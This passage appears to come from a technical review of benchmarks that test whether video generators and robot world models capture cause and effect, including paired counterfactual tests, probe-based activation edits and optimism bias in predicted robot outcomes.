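Much everyday cause and effect, such as wiping a plate to remove dirt, has little to do with equations of motion. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators for this kind of knowledge by adapting a method from research on infants, who show surprise when an event runs backwards. In place of surprise, the test measures the model's error in estimating noise. It adds the same noise to a clip and to its reversed copy, has the model estimate the noise in each, and compares the errors. Because the model was trained on ordinary video, a larger error means that the model assigns the clip a lower likelihood. The score is the percentage of clips for which the reversed copy gives the larger error, so guessing would yield 50%.

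Xie and colleagues tested 13 open models, released between 2023 and 2025, on 1,232 real clips of everyday scenes, physics experiments, people and animals. The best model, LTX-Video-2B, scored 58.9%, while people who judged the same clips scored 79.1%. On the 500 everyday scenes, 11 of the 13 models scored below 40%, meaning they usually rated the reversed clip as more likely. Xie and colleagues think these models have learned how images change smoothly from frame to frame but not which way time runs. But a model that couldn't tell which way time runs would score near 50%, so something else must also affect the error measure.

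A reversed clip can look odd for reasons unrelated to cause and effect. A car driving backwards along a motorway is merely unusual, whereas a broken vase reassembling under a hammer shows an effect before its cause. Xie and colleagues had a vision-language model sort the clips by whether they showed a visible cause and effect, and compared scores on the two groups. People did 8.7 percentage points better on the causal clips (85.1% against 76.4%). Wan2.1-14B, the best model on this measure, did 5.9 points better, about two thirds of the human difference, but it was much less accurate on both groups (54.8% and 48.9%). LTX-Video-2B, the best model at telling forward from backward, had a difference of about zero.

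Larger models tended to do better, so the newest ones may score higher. Xie and colleagues could not test closed commercial models, because the method needs access to a model's weights. The test measures only association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Recognising that vases don't reassemble requires learning only which sequences of events are common. A model trained on the 1,000 clips of the parked van could recognise every reversed crash and still have learned that braking is dangerous. Xie and colleagues define causality as visible cause and effect, and say that interventions are outside their scope.

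### Reading a state and setting it

All these tests evaluate a model by its videos or its errors. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers a network computes internally. If some activations represented the truck's weight or its driver's attention, a tester could change them and let the model generate the rest. This would intervene directly on the hidden state, whereas a prompt can only suggest it.

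To examine whether this works, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona of Caltech trained small networks on two artificial worlds in which they could compute the correct result of every edit (*When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, 2026).

One world was the board game Othello, where a player encloses a line of the opponent's tokens and thereby flips them to the other colour. The network saw only lists of moves, never a board, and learned to predict which moves were legal next. Brodjian and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate model that reads the position on the board from the activations. To edit the position, they shifted the activations until the probe read a board with one token flipped, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that were legal on that board. Their measure is

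(d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new),

where d_old is the distance between the network's prediction and the correct answer for the old board, and d_new the distance to the correct answer for the edited one. It runs from −1, if the edit does nothing, to +1, if it works perfectly. In ordinary Othello it was +0.82.

They then removed the flipping rule. Under one set of rules, each square always received the same colour. The probe read the board perfectly, yet the edits had practically no effect (−0.95). The network had never needed to represent colour separately from the square, and no game had included a square with the other colour. Road footage has similar gaps. If every driver stops for a person on a crossing, a model can learn to recognise people on crossings perfectly but have no basis for predicting what happens when a car drives on.

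The other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant speed, and the network sees a row of 128 brightness values, as if through a narrow slit. A simple probe explained 87% of the variation in the discs' positions and speeds. But when Brodjian and colleagues used probes to move a disc, their two editing methods scored −0.10 and −0.16, far below the +0.4 they required for success. Accurate probe readings are also weak evidence that the network has learned anything, because the probe may be extracting information already present in the input. A somewhat more powerful probe did almost as well on an untrained network, except where a disc could vanish for several frames.

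One method of editing did work in Rayworld. Brodjian and colleagues trained another small network to predict the activations from the simulator's state, then overwrote the activations with its output, which scored +0.59. The method seems to have worked by writing a half-finished image of the next frame, so its success does not show that the original network represents where the discs are. A tester might not care, as long as the resulting video is right. However, the method needs many examples of activations paired with the true state, and nobody has those for road grip or a driver's intentions. The main results also cover only the next frame, whereas a counterfactual about a merge has to stay accurate for several seconds.

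### What the case for learning proves

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, show that Google DeepMind's Veo 3 can solve a broad variety of visual tasks without specific training for them. This supports the optimists, because it is hard to explain if video generators only copy. But the result doesn't show whether they respond correctly to an intervention, because a model can solve many visual tasks by knowing what usually goes together.

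Another argument is that models represent physics better than their videos show. A 2026 paper by Esmati and colleagues, subtitled *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show*, examines whether a model's activations distinguish physically plausible events from implausible ones, according to Brodjian and colleagues. If they do, some of the bad physics arises between the activations and the pixels, and better training might remove it. But given the Rayworld results, researchers would need to check whether a probe does much worse on an untrained network and whether changing the activations changes the video as it should. Until those checks are done, the tester has only the video to go by, whatever the activations contain.

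The most general argument is mathematical. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal. The proof also gives a way to work out which variables influence which, by observing how the agent's choices vary from one change to the next. In the parked-van example, an agent that had learned only that braking goes with crashes would never brake, and would do badly as soon as children became more common.

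The theorem applies only to agents that are already robust, and it does not show that watching video makes them so. Kang and colleagues' models failed outside their training range, so the theorem cannot be used to infer what they had learned. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the events that determine its payoff, such as a doctor's diagnosis. It does not cover a merge, because the truck driver reacts to the taxi.

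Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, do allow actions to change the environment. They consider an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals, each involving many steps. They prove that its choices alone are enough to recover the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. The estimate improves as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step need not contain any such model. These probabilities describe the effects of actions, so they belong to Pearl's second level. But the proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, so it does not cover the case of the hidden child. A video generator is also not an agent with goals, so the result applies better to the policy being tested than to the generator that simulates its surroundings.

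Both theorems therefore leave open whether a given generator has learned causes. Testers have to find out by experiment, for instance with paired tests, which change one detail and compare the two videos. The theorems do support the idea that a model has to cope with many different interventions before anyone can credit it with a causal model. Training on interventions is an obvious way to develop that ability.

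In a small demonstration, Brodjian and colleagues tested their suspicion that their Rayworld network kept no record of the discs' positions because it could predict the next frame without one. They showed each frame from a different, externally chosen viewpoint, and fixed the network's internal state before giving it the next viewpoint, so that the state had to work for every possible view. In a version with eight brightness values, the scores for the two probe-based edits improved from +0.21 and −0.07 to +0.55 and +0.42. With 128 values the gain was smaller. When the network still had access to the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the gain disappeared, as their theory had predicted.

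For robots, the equivalent is to record actions that a competent operator would not choose, including ones that fail. When actions are varied randomly or deliberately, they no longer depend on what the driver knows, which corrects the error in the braking example. But this only shows the effects of the machine's own actions. To learn what would have happened had the truck driver looked, a tester would need training data in which drivers' attention varied independently of the traffic around them. A robotaxi fleet has no way to vary other drivers' attention, though it can vary its own braking a little.

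## Does the generated future change correctly when one detail changes?

A paired test checks how a video generator responds to a change. The tester generates two videos from the same start, changing one detail for the second, and scores the difference between them. The test needs only the videos, not access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed commercial models.

Most benchmarks score one clip at a time, so they can miss the most important failure for counterfactual testing, which is a video that doesn't change when the prompt does. Suppose a tester asks for two videos of a car approaching a queue, one with the prompt "brake gently" and one with "brake hard", and the generator returns the same footage of moderate braking for both. A judge scoring each clip separately would pass both, because each shows a solid car slowing smoothly on a stable road, more or less as the prompt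 asked. Yet the generator is useless for comparing the two ways of braking, because the car stops in the same distance whichever one the prompt requests.

In a paired test, whatever depends on the changed detail must change in the right direction, and everything else must stay the same. If the car brakes harder, its stopping distance must shorten, but the buildings must not move and the car ahead must not become a bus. Both requirements are necessary, because a model could meet the first with a clip of an unrelated street and the second by producing the same clip twice.

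To apply these demands, someone has to know beforehand which details depend on which others. This is easy for brakes and dominoes but harder for the merge. If the taxi goes first, the truck's colour should stay the same, but the truck's speed may change, and nobody can say exactly how much. Paired tests have therefore concentrated on physics.

### A yellow cab, from prompt to score

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 319 pairs of prompts built on frames from real recordings of driving and robot arms. Two specialists, one from each field, reviewed 1,000 clips and listed what could have changed the outcome. They settled on six physical variables. Three describe the surroundings (surface friction, the material or medium, and obstacles), and three describe the action (where it is applied, how hard, and when).

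One pair starts from a frame in which the camera car is following a yellow cab at the same speed. The frame comes from just before the action, so both futures are still possible. The two prompts describe the camera and the scene in the same words, but the camera car holds its speed in the first and brakes sharply in the second. Neither prompt mentions the gap between the cars, because the generator is supposed to work out that the gap must grow if the camera car brakes and the cab drives on.

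In one of the generated pairs, the clip at constant speed looked fine. In the braking clip, however, the gap shrank.

The judge, Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives both clips and both prompts and answers yes-or-no questions under four headings, which give the score its name, APEO:

| | Each clip alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Does the car or robot do what the prompt asked? | Do the two actions visibly differ in the way the prompts require? |
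| Physics | Is the clip free of teleporting, melting and unexplained forces? | Do the paths match until the change, then part plausibly? |
| Environment | Do the background and the camera stay stable? | Are the two backgrounds nearly identical? |
| Outcome | (not scored) | Do the clips end in the correct difference? |

The cab pair fails on outcome because the gap changed in the wrong direction. In a check on 421 samples, the judge agreed with human raters on 82% of decisions, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (84%).

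The score for a pair is the average of the four paired answers, which makes weak results look better than they are. A generator that returns the same footage twice fails on adherence, physics and outcome but passes on environment because the backgrounds match, so it scores 25%. HunyuanVideo-1.5 also scored exactly 25% on 30 overtaking pairs. Each individual clip passed on physics and the backgrounds matched in every pair, but no pair showed the right difference.

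### What nine generators did

| Model | Clips scored singly | Paired score | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
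| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (open) | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5 (open) | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No model reaches 52% on the paired score. The four open models average 28%, hardly more than a generator would score by ignoring the change. The last column is more useful for a what-if question, and there the best model is right in fewer than half of the pairs. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Seedance 2.0 ranks first when the judge scores clips one at a time, but third on pairs, almost ten points behind the leader.

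Of the 2,871 generated pairs, 2,159 did not end in the correct difference. In 59% of these failures, both clips ended in the same state. In 50%, the action in the prompt never properly took place, and in 10% the difference went the wrong way, as with the cab. (One pair can fall into several of these groups.)

Only a small share of the failures show up solely when the two clips are compared. In 314 pairs, both clips passed every single-clip check, and only 8.3% of those pairs, about 26, had the wrong outcome. In nearly all the other failed pairs, at least one clip also had a visible defect. About 92% of the 314 clean pairs showed the correct difference, compared with about 25% of all pairs, so a tester who discarded every pair with a defective clip could trust the rest far more. However, this would remove 89% of the pairs, and the remaining pairs would probably come from the easier situations.

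Accuracy varied widely with the kind of change. Averaged over the nine models, the outcome was correct in 40.4% of pairs that changed how hard an action was, 30.9% for its position, 23.9% for material or medium, 15.5% for obstacles, 15.3% for timing and 14.2% for surface friction. In one friction pair, a car brakes hard on a dry road and on a frozen one. The generator drew the snow correctly, but the car stopped in about the same distance on both roads.

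Cai and colleagues think the models respond to what is visible, and that friction is difficult because the first frame does not show it. That explanation fits the worst result, 7.4% for changes in an object's mass, but it fits the frozen road less well. Where the real frame contradicted the prompt, they used an image model to edit it, for instance by adding snow. A generator that starts from a snowy road and draws more snow has the visual cue but lacks the connection between snow and stopping distance, perhaps because few drivers in its training footage brake hard on ice.

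The low score for timing is more worrying for a merge, where the outcome depends on which car moves first. In some overtaking pairs, the camera car accelerates before the car in front does in one version and after it does in the other, which should leave very different gaps. For one such pair, the judge noted that the positions were "only marginally different between the two timing conditions".

Doing well on one task also did not mean a model would do well on a similar one. Grok Imagine was right in all 14 pairs that changed how hard a car accelerates, but in none of the 18 that compared braking with holding speed behind another vehicle. These samples are small, with one video per prompt. A model that was right 15% of the time would score 0 out of 18 in about one of every 20 such tests.

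A generator might fail because it cannot predict the outcome or because it cannot render it. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues added the correct outcome to Grok Imagine's prompts (for example, that the gap increases). The share of correct outcomes rose only from 45% to 52%, so most of the difficulty seems to be in producing the motion. A safety tester could not use such hints anyway, because the test is meant to find the outcome.

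### Dominoes with one missing

What-If World checks only the direction of a change. It would pass a generator in which hard braking shortens the stopping distance by one metre instead of 15. To check the size and location of the effect, a tester needs a reference for both futures. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* gets these references from a physics simulator. Its benchmark, CausalCascade, consists of 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, such as a ball that tips a seesaw, which sends a second ball into a row of dominoes. The simulator then reruns the scenes with an object deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass. This produced 2,832 variants, and 225 of them are used to test nine open models.

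The scores measure how much the areas of motion in the simulator's video and the generated video overlap. For each video, a program marks every part of the picture where something moves at any time during the clip. It then divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in at least one. If each video has motion in 100 squares and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas.

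For an intervention there are two simulated videos, before and after the change, and two generated ones. The program sorts the motion in each pair into three parts. S is motion that occurs only before the change, so the intervention suppressed it. A is motion that occurs only after the change, so the intervention added it. P is motion that occurs in both. With a star for the simulator and a hat for the generator, the two measures are

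Effect = (|S* ∩ Ŝ| + |A* ∩ Â|) / (|S* ∪ Ŝ| + |A* ∪ Â|)

Preserve = |P* ∩ P̂| / |P* ∪ P̂|.

Effect measures whether the right things changed, and Preserve whether the right things stayed.

If the fifth domino is removed from a row of ten that would all fall, only the first four should fall. The suppressed motion S* is that of dominoes 5 to 10, and the preserved motion P* is that of dominoes 1 to 4. Suppose a generator leaves out the fifth domino but still shows the others falling. It suppresses only the missing domino's motion, so its Effect is 1/6, or 0.17. It keeps nine dominoes falling where four should, so its Preserve is 4/9, or 0.44. A second generator shows just the first three dominoes falling in both clips. Its Effect is 0 because the intervention doesn't change the motion it generates, yet its Preserve is 3/4, so a high Preserve means little without a high Effect.

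The paper describes a real case much like the first. Moving one domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork, but most of the dominoes beyond the fork fell in both generated videos.

The nine models' scores were very low for every kind of intervention:

| Intervention | Pairs | Effect, average | Effect, best model | Preserve, average | Preserve, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
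| Delete an object | 50 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Move it | 50 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Change its size | 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Change its mass | 75 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The paper concludes that models neither produce the right consequences nor confine the changes to what the intervention affects. The Effect scores support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, because a model can only preserve the right motion if it generated that motion to begin with. In unchanged scenes, the best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, overlapped with the simulator by 0.31, and its Preserve scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.30. For MAGI-1, the overlap was 0.13 and the Preserve scores were 0.10 to 0.11. Poor prediction of the original scene probably accounts for much of the apparent failure to confine changes.

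The measures may also give a low score to a generator that has the physics right. Each scene has only one reference future, and in a long chain of collisions a tiny difference at the start can send a ball elsewhere. Even the real-world repeats that Tragoudaras and colleagues filmed barely overlapped. The overlap used for Effect and Preserve is more lenient than theirs because it ignores timing, and the prompts list each object's mass as well as friction and bounciness. Still, an Effect of 0.03 would be easier to interpret next to the score of a second simulation with slightly different starting positions.

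Unlike the other three interventions, a change of mass isn't visible in the first frame. Both generations in a pair use the same seed, so the inputs differ only in the number of kilograms in the prompt. The changes are large, by a factor of between about 1.6 and 100. In one scene, a barrel with a different mass should have taken another path and come to rest on the other side, but the generated barrel rocked back and forth in nearly the same way in both videos. On average, the Effect for mass was only slightly below that for the visible interventions. This isn't evidence that the models used the number, because all the scores are so close to zero that chance overlap could account for much of them. A tester who types a heavier load into the prompt for the merge has little reason to expect the video to show a longer stopping distance.

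### Failures before the cause comes into play

CausalCascade also tests the effect of prompts that give more away. The first version of each prompt describes only the scene, the second adds the event that starts the chain, and the third narrates the whole chain. The models' average score on questions about which events occurred and in what order rose from 0.19 with the first version to 0.33 with the third. The overlap with the simulator at each moment rose only from 0.043 to 0.067, and reached only 0.104 even when a program stretched and compressed the timing to find the best fit. As with Grok Imagine, the models gained more information about what should happen than ability to show it happening.

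The researchers also identified the first failure in each of 90 generated videos. In 84.4% of cases, the scene did not hold together, for instance because an object vanished or changed shape, or an expected event did not occur. In the other 15.6%, the first failure came later, in the causal path, the order of events or the final result. Similarly, in What-If World, the action never properly took place in half of the failed pairs.

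So the low scores in both benchmarks are weak evidence about whether generators capture cause and effect. If the ball never rolls, the video can't show whether the model would have stopped the chain at the missing domino. Models with more stable scenes could score higher just by completing the events, and only then would the tests measure how well they handle consequences. For safety testing today, the reason for a failure matters less, because a video in which the truck dissolves during the merge supports no conclusion about the taxi.

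### A different camera, a different colour

A driving policy can also change what the camera sees without changing the physics. If one policy keeps to the left of the lane and another to the right, the same truck appears from two angles. The generator should render it equally well from both.

Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) test this kind of stability in *CRONOS*. They rendered 2,025 reference videos of three simple events in a game engine: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and comes out again. They varied the scene, the object and its colour or texture in all three events, and the camera position in the first two. They simulated each set-up three times, with a low, medium and high value for a physical property such as the moving object's mass. They then compare the generated motion with all three versions and keep the best match. This is fairer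 than using a single reference, because one image cannot show how heavy an object is, but it also means that a generator can do well even if it always moves objects as though they had the same mass.

A video counts as a success only if it passes five checks, which cover the background, the motion, the objects' appearance, their shape, and the physical plausibility of the event. MiniMax-H3 had the highest success rate, 36%. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super succeeded in 30% of cases when it received five opening frames and in 19% when it received one. The other models' success rates ranged from 1% to 23%.

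To measure stability, Begiristain and colleagues take a group of videos that differ in one respect, such as camera position, and calculate how far their quality scores lie apart. They divide this by the typical difference between two seeds:

sensitivity = average of d_m(g) / σ_m,

where d_m(g) is the average difference in score m within group g, and σ_m the average difference in that score between seeds. A sensitivity of 1 means that moving the camera affects quality as much as generating the video again with new noise.

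In collisions, changing the colour or texture gave sensitivities from 0.57 to 1.25, depending on the model. Changing the camera position gave 1.08 to 1.71, so for every model it mattered more than changing the seed. This makes it harder to compare two policies, because they steer the camera along different paths and the generator's errors may differ with the view. The problem may be smaller for driving simulators, which usually start from several frames of video. In the models that Begiristain and colleagues tested with both one and five opening frames, using five lowered the average sensitivity in 10 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two.

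Begiristain and colleagues point out that sensitivity measures how much the quality of the videos varies, not whether their content changes correctly. A generator whose collisions all score 0.2 has a sensitivity of zero and looks perfectly consistent. One that scores 0.9 from the front and 0.7 from the side looks worse, although it is much better from both angles. In practice, this flaw did not decide the ranking, because the models with low success rates were mostly also the erratic ones (the correlation between success and sensitivity was −0.87). Still, testers should always read the sensitivity together with the success rate.

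Begiristain and colleagues test what they call "counterfactual physical consistency", but this property is not counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because the generator receives a new scene each time and no information about how an earlier one ended. The same is true of What-If World. Its pairs test what would follow from each of two actions, which belongs to Pearl's second level, intervention.

CausalCascade comes closer because its simulator keeps everything except the edited object the same in both runs, including hidden properties, so the reference videos form a true counterfactual pair. But the generator is not given the first reference video, so it cannot learn from that video's outcome, and sharing a seed does not make up for this. A perfect score on any of the three benchmarks would therefore not show whether a generator could replay the particular merge the taxi recorded.

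The results also come mainly from rendered scenes. Begiristain and colleagues filmed a few real versions of their events and had seven models continue them from one image. They regard the gap between rendered and real scenes as small, because the scores stayed in similar ranges and the mistakes looked alike. But the success rate fell from 36% to 16% for MiniMax-H3 and from 19% to 9% for Cosmos3-Super. With 315 generated videos in all, these figures are rough.

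### From the benchmarks to the merge

All three benchmarks control the generator through text and opening images, and text specifies an intervention only loosely. "A maximum-effort rapid launch" does not correspond to any particular acceleration, and a generator may link the phrase to racing footage, with a different road and different drivers. A world model like XPeng's instead takes a list of driving actions, which leaves much less to interpretation. It may respond to braking far better than the text-driven models, or it may have learned the same wrong lesson from its footage. We can't tell which from these benchmarks, but the same paired method would work. A tester could request braking at two and at six metres per second squared and measure both stopping distances.

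Another limit is that CausalCascade and CRONOS include only open models. Begiristain and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot reproduce results from closed systems, and add that open models often do better on physics benchmarks. On What-If World, however, closed models had an average paired score of 43%, against 28% for open ones, so the other two benchmarks may understate what the best generators can do. Open models are also improving. From a single image, Cosmos3-Super succeeded 19% of the time on CRONOS, against 12% and 8% for the two versions of its predecessor.

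What-If World's rules for other road users are a more basic obstacle. In one group of driving pairs, the camera car either holds its speed or accelerates towards the vehicle in front. The judge's instructions require that vehicle, and all others nearby, to behave the same way in both clips. This keeps the comparison controlled, but the same assumption made log replay invalid for the merge. If the taxi no longer yields, the correct video should also show the truck driver reacting. Under such a rule, a generator could lose points for showing the truck braking, while one that showed it driving into the taxi would comply fully.

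One video per prompt is too few when the outcome depends on chance. A generator trained on the parked-van footage produces a crash in 18% of clips with hard braking and 0.7% of clips without it. A tester who generates one clip of each has about an 81% chance of seeing no crash in either and finding nothing wrong. With 100 clips of each, the tester would see about 18 crashes with braking and perhaps one without it. Anyone who knows that braking helps would then recognise that the generator reverses the effect.

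## When a robot's action fails in reality, does the generated video show it failing?

A robot reaches for a piece of fruit, misses it and raises an empty gripper. A world model that receives the first camera image and the robot's exact movements should generate a video of an empty gripper. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the generated gripper picks up the fruit.

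They found the error with the most direct check available. The tester records a real robot, gives a world model the same first frame and list of actions, and compares the generated video with the recording. The recording is the reference execution, the real or physically simulated run against which a generated rollout is compared. Unlike the prompt-based benchmarks, this check specifies the actions exactly and doesn't require anyone to work out beforehand what should happen. Because of hidden state, a model with sound physics can still fail to match the recorded outcome of a close call.

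### A correct arm and a wrong object

Duan and colleagues collected 335 recordings of four tasks: moving fruit between a table and containers, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening or closing drawers. In 175 recordings, a person remotely operates one of two robots, the AgiBot G2 or the YAM. In 100, a person does the task by hand, and in 60, a policy controls the G2. The human-operated recordings last about two minutes and contain many consecutive attempts, about 40% of which fail. Without these failures, a model could score well by always showing success.

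The researchers tested seven world models, five on the robots and three on the hands, including Nvidia's Cosmos 3 on both. Before the G2 test, they trained the robot models further on 1,779 one-minute recordings of the same tasks. About a fifth of the attempts in those recordings fail, so the models had seen failed grasps. Each model then replayed the recorded actions open loop.

Four scores, each from 0 to 100, compare the generated video with the real recording. To score the outcome, the language model GPT-5.5 writes short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table", then checks whether they hold in the generated image. The position score measures how close the arm and objects stay to their recorded positions, with full marks within 30 pixels and none beyond 150. The appearance score compares only the parts of the image that show the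 arm and objects. For models that generate several camera views, a fourth score checks whether the arm is in the right place in every view.

| Model on the G2 (first 30 seconds / full episode) | Outcome | Position | Appearance | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 / 60 | 81 / 73 | 68 / 56 | 73.86 / 63.33 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 / 33 | 67 / 25 | 41 / 21 | 53.99 / 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 53 / 38 | 54 / 18 | 44 / 25 | 50.56 / 27.08 |
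| Ctrl-World | 51 / 38 | 57 / 29 | 41 / 23 | 49.59 / 30.40 |
| IRASim | 56 / 42 | 54 / 38 | 38 / 25 | 49.20 / 35.04 |

The position score averages the arm and the object, which hides a large gap between them. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm and 45 for the object, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. Every model had this gap, on both robots and on human hands. The actions almost fully determine where the arm goes, but the model has to infer what the object does. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 over full episodes for placing the arm correctly in all three camera views, but only 60 for outcomes. A tester who sees the arm follow its commands perfectly can easily trust the rest of the video too much.

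In one drawer recording, the generated video scored 81 for position and 0 for outcome. The real robot closed all the drawers, but the video left one open. This error makes the robot look worse than it was. WorldOracle's main scores don't separate such errors from cases where the video turns a real failure into a success, so they show that the videos often get the outcome wrong, but not how often they hide a failure. The outcome score is also somewhat generous. GPT-5.5 describes every object whose state it can see clearly, including those the robot never touched, so a video in which nothing moves can still earn credit.

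On the 60 recordings of a policy, IRASim had the highest outcome score, 62 against 57 for GE-Sim 2.0, although its position score was far lower, 52 against 79. With so few recordings, the five-point difference may be chance. Still, GE-Sim 2.0 tracked the arm much better without scoring higher on outcomes.

Duan and colleagues are not neutral, since most of them work at AgiBot or Nvidia and several helped build GE-Sim 2.0 or DreamDojo. GE-Sim 2.0, which leads the table, was originally trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the robot in the test. On the less familiar YAM robot, its lead over the first 30 seconds was 7 points instead of about 20. Over full YAM episodes it scored 49 for outcomes, behind Cosmos 3 (63) and IRASim (53). Duan and colleagues point out the G1 connection themselves and have released the recordings and code, so others can repeat the comparison.

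### Why long videos drift

Every robot model's average score fell as the video grew longer. Cosmos 3's score fell by half between the first 30 seconds and the full two minutes, while GE-Sim 2.0's fell by a seventh. Like OmniDreams, these models build on their own earlier output. Cosmos 3 generates 16 frames at a time and receives only one earlier frame. If the gripper hides the fruit in that frame, the model has no record of where the fruit was. GE-Sim 2.0 receives four frames spread over the past, as well as images that mark where each gripper should be. Either feature could explain why its score fell less, but Duan and colleagues warn that the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

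A wrong outcome also affects later attempts. If the real fruit stayed on the table but the generated fruit is in the basket, the next attempt starts from a different scene. In the generated video, the robot then reaches for a fruit that isn't there, so we can learn little about the second grasp by comparing the rest of the video with the real run.

Results on short clips do not show which model will perform best on longer ones. On the G2, Cosmos 3 was second best for videos of up to 60 seconds, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds. A developer who wants to test two-minute tasks therefore has to evaluate the models on videos of that length.

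### Why a failed grasp becomes a success

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, study one direction of error, which they call optimism bias: a world model's tendency to show success after actions that fail in reality. They define it as the share

P(video shows success | the actions fail in reality).

In a safety test, a video that wrongly shows the robot succeeding is worse than one that wrongly shows it failing, because it can hide a hazard. A false failure only leads the developer to make an unnecessary check.

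The likely cause is the training data. Robot developers mostly record successful demonstrations and often filter out the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's output then depends strongly on how similar scenes usually end and only weakly on the particular action. Suppose nine in ten training videos that begin with a gripper near an apple end with the apple in the basket. Based on the opening scene alone, the odds that a generated video shows success are 9 to 1. If a loosened grip shifts those odds towards failure by only a factor of three, they fall to 3 to 1, and three quarters of the generated videos still show the apple reaching the basket.

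More failures in the data would help, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show that their number is not the only thing that matters. Suppose each situation x appears in the training data with just one action, a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) there is then another,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores the action altogether and makes exactly the same predictions on the training data. Training cannot favour one over the other, even if half the recordings show failures. A model can learn that a cluttered table often ends in a dropped cup without learning that a firmer grip would have saved it.

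Training data that includes two actions from the same situation, one successful and one not, can distinguish a predictor that uses the action from one that ignores it. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success, ideally 50%, so its log loss is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The proof shows only that a model *may* ignore actions, since a real network can also learn about alternatives from similar situations. Without paired actions, the data lacks the comparison that was present in the parked-van footage but distorted by the drivers' hidden knowledge.

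### Actions that were supposed to fail

Yang and colleagues tested for optimism bias by spoiling actions that normally succeed. They halved the grip force, opened the hand too early, tilted the wrists, shook the arms during contact, made the arm overshoot or let the object slip on the way. For models that take text, they described the same fault in words. They tested 12 model configurations and collected 16,704 human judgments on 906 videos. Most of the judgments concern other questions or contribute only to totals. Complete optimism labels for individual models cover only 88 videos from three models. People saw a false success in 60% of the videos from DreamDojo's small version, 38% of those from Happy Horse and none of those from Wan2.1.

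Even this small sample is hard to interpret, because the paper reports two conflicting sets of results. In its detailed analysis, the broader rate of optimism bias is 83% for DreamDojo, 62% for Happy Horse and 3% for Wan2.1. In a table from its pilot study, the rates are 23%, 36% and 50%, which reverses the models' order.

The scores for all 12 configurations come from an automatic judge, which compares late frames of the normal video and the spoiled one. If the object is in roughly the same place in both, the judge records optimism bias. But a model that never picks anything up also leaves the object in the same place in both videos. The small DreamDojo, before further training on a particular robot, completed only 14% of the *normal* tasks. The automatic score is therefore a useful measure of whether the model responds to a change of action, but not of false success.

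With that caution, one result fits the training-data explanation. After further training on mostly successful recordings, the small DreamDojo completed 92% of normal tasks, up from 14%, but the share of spoiled actions that visibly changed its result fell from 49% to 23%. In the large version, however, that share was 13% both before and after the further training.

Yang and colleagues assumed that every altered action sequence would fail under correct physics, and did not test this on a robot. Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of fault in a simulator at several strengths, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, including 178 of the 336 at full strength. They used a different robot and different tasks, so these rates do not carry over to MiraBench. But the results show that sequences that look certain to fail often succeed. When one does, a video showing success is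 correct, yet MiraBench would count it as bias.

### What a predicted success is worth

Xu and colleagues ran every altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot and recorded the result, so they knew which ones failed. Their method, CureWM, divides a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and placement. It leaves the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, then introduces one of the faults at increasing strength. It then further trains a released model on the original data and the new recordings, including both failures and successes, without changing the model's architecture or training objective. The training data therefore includes sequences that begin similarly but have different actions and outcomes.

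The largest test used Cosmos Policy, a robot model that chooses actions, predicts future images and scores how well things will go. Xu and colleagues counted a score, or value, above 0.5 as a predicted success. The tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of simulated manipulation tasks. For the repair, they added 242 failures and 580 successes, then tested the model on 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences built from other demonstrations.

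| Model | Failing actions rated as successes | Successful actions rated as successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 79.1% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
| More training on the original data | 79.5% | 69.0% | 0.87 |
| After repair | 30.2% | 62.0% | 2.1 |

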